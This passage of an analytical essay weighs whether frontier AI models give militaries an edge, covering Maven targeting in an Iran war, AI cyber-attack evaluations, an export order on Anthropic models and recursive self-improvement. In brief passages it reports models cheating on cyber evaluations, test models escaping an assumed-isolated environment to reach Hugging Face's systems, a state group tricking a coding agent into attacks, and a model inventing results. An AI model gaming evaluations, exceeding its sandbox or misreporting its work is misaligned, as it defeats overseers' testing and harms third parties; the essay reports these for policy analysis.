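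The exercise result comes from a Georgetown University study and deserves more weight, but it compares an exercise with a war. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy and real losses, and it used older computers. More importantly, Claude can't explain the saving in staff, because Palantir only announced in November 2024, after the exercises had been assessed, that it would bring Claude to classified networks. An older LLM may have helped a little, since Palantir's platform had offered some other AI models earlier.

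Only the anonymous official's figures, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, separate the effect of computer vision from that of the LLM. Suppose that preparing a set of targets once took 50 hours. Computer vision cuts this to 5 hours, saving 45, and the LLM cuts it to 1, saving another 4. But if the staff still work the full 50 hours, they produce ten sets with computer vision and fifty once the LLM is added, so the LLM accounts for 40 of the 49 extra sets. Critics of the chip controls can cite the hours saved and defenders can cite the extra output, but both calculations depend on the same unverified claim.

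Part of the tenfold gain may also come from data integration. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before these tools people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis (100 ÷ 3) without any vision model or LLM. Cukor was speaking loosely, and no software does all the gathering, but if he was even roughly right, a military could improve a great deal just by connecting its databases.

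### The strikes on Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but doesn't explain the comparison. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the attack was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing that opened the Iraq War in 2003. If so, US forces managed half as much 23 years earlier without Maven, though with a far larger staff.

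Weapons improved in those years as well. About a third of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003 were unguided. The Small Diameter Bomb, a guided weapon that entered service in 2006, lets an aircraft carry four bombs in the space of one. Israel also took part in the campaign against Iran, so American forces had fewer targets to strike. The planners also had time to prepare, since the Post's sources said that the system generated targets while the attack was still a possibility. The total for the first day therefore does not show how fast the targets were chosen.

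A simple rule helps to separate these causes:

strikes per day = the smallest of (targets ready, strikes that aircraft and weapons can deliver, strikes that commanders can approve)

Faster targeting lets a force hit more targets only when targeting speed is the limit. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that CSIS found a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The software had not become slower, so the limit was probably aircraft, weapons or the number of worthwhile targets left. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

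Daily totals could hide a benefit of faster planning, however. A staff that can plan a strike in ten minutes instead of a day can hit a missile launcher that hides again within an hour. Klare reports that American officials value Maven's speed mainly because it lets them hit Iranian forces repeatedly and keep those forces from recovering. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in Iran, so outsiders can't tell how many such targets it helped strike.

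The strikes also did not end the war. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism applies more to American strategy than to the software, which did what its users wanted. But it still weakens the case that faster targeting gives a decisive advantage, because the war continued even though the United States also had better aircraft, weapons and intelligence than Iran. A list of targets would matter even less against an enemy that can shoot down many of the aircraft, until its air defenses were gone.

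### Errors and civilian deaths

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156, in O'Connor's account, to nearly 200, in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, and most of the dead were children. Preliminary findings reported in the American press suggest that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the school as a target because the agency had not noticed a change to the site. The building had belonged to the military base next door until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016.

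Observers disagree about AI's role in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. RUSI, a British defense institute, agrees, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven; Sankar disputes this. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the military had used Claude for the strike.

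Defense One argues that targeting had outpaced people's ability to verify it. This is plausible if the staff was small. If a cell of 20 reviews 1,000 targets and each target gets ten minutes of one person's attention, each member spends more than eight hours on review, and ten minutes may not be enough to find a fence that the records omit. A cell of 2,000 could spend 100 times as long on every target. How many people reviewed the Iranian targets, and for how long, is not public, so rushed review is a risk of smaller staffs but not an established cause of the deaths in Minab.

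A more capable model would not necessarily have prevented the strike, because any model that relies on the database repeats its errors. A model that compared the records with recent satellite pictures might have detected the fence. Palantir says it has since added AI agents to check a step in the process. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

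Narrow models carry the same danger. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. A Maven vision model found a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in the judgment about who was inside.

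Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's models in December 2017, and found no evidence that the models reduced civilian harm. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. The military has not disclosed which strikes used the models, so a change in the number or type of strikes could also explain an increase.

### Replacing Claude

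A 2026 contract dispute offers some evidence of how much the choice of model matters. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude.

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites BBC sources who say Claude was still part of Maven, and of operations against Iran, until the week before the Pentagon announced it had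 stopped using it. Both accounts could be partly right if the main functions moved early and some users kept using Claude.

Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these models are not "plug and play". Most of the difficulty she describes comes from integration. A new model needs approval for classified networks and connections to other software, and its users need to learn how it behaves. A weaker model that an army had used for two years would be just as hard to remove, so the delay is little evidence of how good the model has to be.

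Sankar told CBS that the replacement had not disrupted operations. He said the Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters anyone can download. Sankar gave no figures, and Palantir benefits if customers believe models are interchangeable. If he is right, the military does not depend on any one company's model. His account does not show that an older model would be good enough, because three of the four replacements he named come from companies at or near the frontier. Nemotron is better evidence for the critics, since open-weight models usually trail the best commercial ones, but Sankar did not say which tasks it performs.

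Michael wants the newest models. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single supplier, which might have fallen behind the frontier and left the troops with a worse model. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending a decision his department had already made, but his remark about Grok suggests that for some tasks a quick answer is worth more than the most capable model. But one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff used Anthropic's powerful Mythos models throughout the dispute, so at least some of them wanted the strongest model they could get.

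A model's access to other software may matter more than either. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI service, which already offered Google's Gemini. An official who used the service told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the lack of connections to other software. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox or let the official build agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a military can buy frontier models and still miss most of the benefit.

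### Whether a year-old model would do

The claimed fivefold gain from LLMs comes from a book published in early 2026, so it describes models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed. If the claim is true, an army with models a year or more behind the frontier can still get a large benefit, and it keeps that benefit when better models appear elsewhere.

None of the evidence from Maven compares an older model with a newer one on the same work. The figures from officials and Palantir compare Maven with working without it, and Michael's remarks concern what users like. A useful test would give staff officers the same reports, maps and orders but models released a year apart, and have experienced planners judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would have to count wrong coordinates and missed schools as well as hours saved.

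Whether a military needs the newest model probably depends on the task. A year-old model can easily summarize a report or turn a question into a database search. Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. Suppose an older model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a newer one 99.8 percent. Few users would notice the difference on a single question. In a chain of 20 steps that nobody checks, the older model finishes without an error 82 percent of the time (0.99^20) and the newer one 96 percent (0.998^20). These rates are invented, but the gap widens in the same way whenever a military lets a model take more steps before a person checks the result.

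Running an LLM for staff work takes much less computing power than training one. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and let each of Maven's estimated 80,000 users process a million tokens a day, which is more than most people read in a week:

80,000 users × 1,000,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day

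An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 470 of them could handle the load. A real service would need several times as many, because demand comes in bursts and generating text uses chips less efficiently than processing input. It would need still more if it ran agents all day. Even 2,000 chips is a small fraction of the tens of thousands used to train a frontier model.

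A shortage of chips would do little to stop this kind of staff work in a military that can already get a good model. Export controls would affect it mainly by making the available models older or worse, and China's armed forces, which also use language models, could get theirs from civilian developers or use published open-weight models. Critics of the controls can add that the staff savings at Scarlet Dragon came before Claude, and that vision models and connected databases did most of what outsiders can verify. They have more trouble explaining why American commanders kept using a frontier model in a war after their own government had ordered its removal. The BBC's sources called the model a critical tool for sorting through large quantities of information.

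Defenders of chip export controls have a stronger argument about the next few years than about the Iran war. In 2026 people still selected the targets, and someone reading an LLM's brief might catch its mistakes. If armies let AI agents carry out whole sequences of planning steps, small differences in reliability between model generations will determine how much work a commander can safely delegate. Agents would also multiply the computing power each headquarters needs.

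## Why cyber operations reward the most capable model

Someone breaking into a computer network has to work out how unfamiliar software behaves, whereas a drone's detector only has to recognize the kinds of vehicle in its training images. The intruder looks for a vulnerability, a mistake that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. A vulnerability the makers don't know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Finding one means reading code, guessing where the programmers made a mistake and testing the guess. Once inside, the intruder has to explore the network, obtain passwords and change plans when something fails.

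Frontier developers already train their models to program and plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If AISI is right, a country would struggle to get a first-rate hacking model by training a small specialized one, although that approach can work for drones.

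Cyber operations also need very little manufacturing. An army with a better detector still has to build every drone that carries it, but it can copy a cyber model onto more chips in minutes. A flaw in a popular program also exists on every computer that runs it. The number of operations a state can attempt therefore depends partly on its supply of data-center chips, which the export controls cover.

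### Attacks on a simulated company network

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. Experts deliberately built weaknesses into the network. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

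Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table adds results from AISI's later tests, including a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published as UK AISI / CAISI (2026). A dash means the published results give no average.

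| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | – | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models as of July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

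The later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Errors accumulate over the 32 steps, as they do in long staff tasks that nobody checks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 7 attempts in 10 would succeed at each step 98.9 percent of the time (0.989^32 ≈ 0.7), and one that finished 1 in 10 would succeed 93.1 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, though, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

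### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also has 96 shorter tasks that each test a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

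In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts. The growth over a period follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year; if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

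These estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't use these tasks to find where it would fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the trend over the past year became about 60 percent steeper, so the lower limit had led AISI to underestimate progress.

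### The gap to the leading Chinese models

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The shorter gap comes from 70 of the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model even at its release. The headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks, although AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because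 it has few of them. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in a broader test of five fields, including cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a gap of 4 to 7 months makes the leader's time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. That would be a modest advantage, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden gains of spring 2026.

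The warning matters because a model a few months behind the leaders can fail at the hardest task, which they complete about half the time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, is an example. On The Last Ones, it did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, and worse than Mythos Preview, an April one, which puts it roughly three to five months behind. But on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, The Decoder reports an average score of 76.2 percent for the leading US models, against 32 percent for Kimi K3. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome on that test, running the attacker's own code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

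The comparison has some limits. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models in its earlier comparison, because it had not tuned its setup to them.

### How many attacks a given number of chips can run

Giving a trained model more computing power improves its results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

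For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the largest budget in AISI's test requires:

100,000,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak can do this in about 14 hours. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without a license could run nearly 1,300 such attempts a day, or about 130 a day if each took a billion tokens. Real systems would run fewer, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Still, a state with one modest data center could attack many networks at once. A chip shortage would therefore mainly limit how many long operations it can run and how much software it can search for flaws.

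Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. At Kimi K3's rate of 1 in 10, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. At 7 in 10, two are enough. Tokens are cheap enough to make 22 attempts affordable. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 for the two older Claude models it used for comparison. Repetition doesn't help with a task that the model can't do at all, as may be true of the hardest part of ExploitBench for Kimi K3.

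Repeated attempts also help less when someone is watching the network. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before being shut out is p / (p + 0.5 × (1 − p)), which is 18 percent for the weaker model and 82 percent for the stronger one. The detection rate is invented, and both models would probably do worse against real defenders. But the better model is more valuable when a failed attempt can end the attack, because the attacker can no longer rely on trying again.

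### What a lead of a few months can achieve

A state with the best model can find a zero-day first and use it before anyone else knows about it. Even a short lead can be useful, because patching the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the company also started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software.

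Outside testing supports part of the claim that such models find serious flaws. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while its predecessor solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that its predecessor had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server.

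The same discoveries can protect computers. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes some precedent for this. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, another common database program, that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

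A government can't fully use a software flaw for both attack and defense. To protect its own computers, it has to tell the software's makers, and their patch then reaches Chinese users too. If it keeps the flaw secret for an attack, its own computers stay exposed until it reports the flaw or a rival finds it. A four-month lead is enough for a company that installs patches within weeks, but not for a hospital or water utility that takes a year. Woodward and Rogoyski think well-resourced defenders may gain from frontier AI while organizations with old systems and few staff fall further behind.

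Open-weight releases also shorten the lead. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests. Anyone with the hardware, including defenders, can run it without supervision. Leads between American companies are even shorter, since GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks. Skeptics cited by Epoch AI add that GPT-5.5's release caused no cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence about what a state could do, because successful spying causes no visible catastrophe and the public version of a model usually has safeguards.

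### Defended networks and state hackers

The Last Ones is easier than a real target. It has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure a path to the goal exists. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI also reported on its *Blog* that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may overstate the models' skill.

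GPT-6 Astra's results show uneven progress. OpenAI says the model meets its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra improved greatly at finding flaws, yet it scored 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. If those tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, Astra barely improved at something spies badly need.

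Evidence from real intrusions is mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organizations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the model sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work.

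In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. Without anyone intending it, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the models' skills can carry over to a real company's network, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against networks whose defenders expect an attack from a foreign government.

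A military cyber operation needs more than a way into the enemy's computers. Its planners must know which system matters to the enemy, how to reach it if it isn't connected to the internet, and what will happen when it stops working. They may also have to keep their access hidden for months until a war starts. Spies, defectors and years of reconnaissance can supply information that a model has no way to find. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, argues that risk depends increasingly on the full system of model, tools and autonomy rather than the model alone. Booz Allen benefits from alarm about AI attacks, but this point also weakens the idea that the best model decides the outcome. A state with experienced hackers and a slightly older model may do better than an inexperienced state with a newer model.

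The 2025 campaign also exposes a weakness in compute denial. The attackers used an American company's model through that company's own service, so they didn't need restricted chips. Chip controls can't stop a rival from using a frontier model if the developer doesn't notice who the customer is.

### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to the models themselves. In a letter, it required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reports, Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

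The stated reason was national security. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

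The government relaxed the order within three weeks. On June 26, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialized model. Mythos 5 was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who said the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Foreign use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. Mint, an Indian newspaper, took the order as a sign that the United States now treated models as strategic assets in their own right, as it had treated chips since 2022.

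The order is good evidence of what American officials believed about frontier models and cyber attacks, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do in a war. It covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, and the government published no criteria for it. It also cut off defenders in allied countries from a tool they had been using. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

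The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* accepts limits on rivals but argues that broader limits would send other customers to foreign competitors. It says that a Chinese model released in June may match Mythos on cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If it means GLM-5.2, AISI's tests contradict the claim about cybersecurity, since that model stalled around step 11 while even the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. The claim about chips matters more for export controls because, if it is true, China trained a model only 4 to 7 months behind in cyber ability without American hardware.

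The magazine also cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on China's most advanced models. Such controls could end the supply of strong Chinese open-weight models to foreign attackers and defenders, but the PLA could still get them domestically.

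## The argument that transformative AI would give a decisive advantage

Some defenders of the chip controls expect far more from a lead in transformative AI than from a lead of a few months in hacking, which helps only for those months. Transformative AI means AI able to change economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. These defenders think the first country to build it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer effectively resist.

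The argument has five premises:

1. Compute drives capability, so the side with more advanced chips builds more capable models.
2. Capable models speed up the research that produces their successors.
3. The leader's advantage therefore grows, or at least persists.
4. The leader turns this advantage into weapons, cyber power and industrial output.
5. Rivals cannot catch up, deter the leader or sabotage its work in time.

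The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8^5). Most governments would still take a one-in-three chance of lasting military inferiority very seriously.

### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000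 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more cautious. He published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had come close to American ones in some respects at lower cost. He argues that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the best models for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to make smarter AI. But he says it is unclear whether American dominance would last. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the export controls he recommends.

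*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. It distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its enemies in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing the position of every missile submarine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a strategic monopoly possible but oppose pursuing one, because they expect rivals to attack the project before it succeeds.

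### Compute, algorithms and the research loop

The link from compute to capability is well supported. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its benchmark scores. But better algorithms also raise capability, and a rival can learn or steal them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year.

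Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, which strengthens the case for chip controls. By one estimate in the same paper, algorithmic progress is 1.5 times a year for small runs and 2.5 times for frontier runs, or about 2 and 6 times over two years. A developer short of compute would therefore gain less from the same ideas, although leading Chinese developers train models far above the smallest scale.

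Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Some writers use the term for any technology that helps improve itself, and others only for AI that has fully automated its own development. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a testable condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stop growing.

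Full automation would not guarantee this, because good ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before it. Economists measure such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The condition is:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

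If the product is below 1, the gains from each round shrink and the acceleration dies out. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To keep the acceleration from dying out, research productivity must then rise by about 15 percent (1/6.5) for every extra point on the index.

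### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the benefit was close to zero in early 2025, productivity rose about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

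They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, surveyed technical workers in 2026 and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation converts these gains to 2 to 4 percent per point. Even these figures may be too high, because in a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who believed they had worked faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

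The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain because it is based on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. A 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development puts progress at tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and the threshold would drop to 7 percent. Anthropic's figure would meet the lower threshold, but METR's would not. Inputs have probably grown faster too, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

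Other measures show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean progress sped up by the same factor. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, and found that models from 2025 did better half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This result is stronger evidence because choosing what to try next is more central to research than writing code, although Anthropic was judging its own product.

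Outsiders may not be able to tell when AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI research can enter a self-amplifying phase before any speed-up is visible, and can also progress rapidly without entering that phase. A government watching benchmark scores could therefore raise the alarm too early or too late.

Compute may limit the pace of AI research even if AI does most of the thinking. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Some steps may also improve much faster than others. If two necessary steps each take half the compute, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of what it was, the total falls by only about half. If experiments remain necessary,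 a chip shortage would therefore hurt a country more once research is automated than it does now.

### What a lead of seven months amounts to

If capability doubles every D months, a country with a lag of L months faces a leader whose capability is higher by this ratio:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

AISI's estimates put leading Chinese open-weight models up to seven months behind in hacking ability. With a seven-month lag, the leader would be 3.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 11 times as capable if it doubles every two. The lag depends partly on how many chips the follower can get.

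Faster progress increases the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's but doesn't necessarily make the lag longer. Suppose the follower is seven months behind, and each country doubles its capability every four months until its models reach a level at which AI research speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months. In the seven months after the leader reaches that level, its advantage grows from 3.4 times to 11 times. Then the follower speeds up too, and the ratio stays at 11. If doubling times kept shrinking, the ratio would keep rising, but the follower would still reach every level seven months after the leader.

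The lag can grow only if something stops the follower from speeding up when it reaches the same stage. A chip shortage could do that, which is why the controls matter so much to people who expect recursive self-improvement. The leader might also use up its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to pause for six months partway through to make sure the systems are under control. A leader seven months ahead would have one month left after such a pause, and at a two-month doubling time its ratio would fall from 11 to 1.4. Amodei expressed a similar worry to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that if the two countries are neck and neck, basically nothing will keep either from pushing ahead.

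None of these numbers is a ratio of military force. A ratio of 3.4 might mean that one side's model can complete tasks that take an expert 34 hours while the other's can complete only 10-hour tasks, but that doesn't mean the first side would destroy 3.4 times as many tanks. The size of the ratio also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues convert the Epoch index into an exponential for mathematical convenience, and on that scale Claude Opus 4.8 is nearly nine million times (e^16) as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far more than the difference in their value to an army.

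A rough way to connect the two is:

military effect = capability^a × everything else

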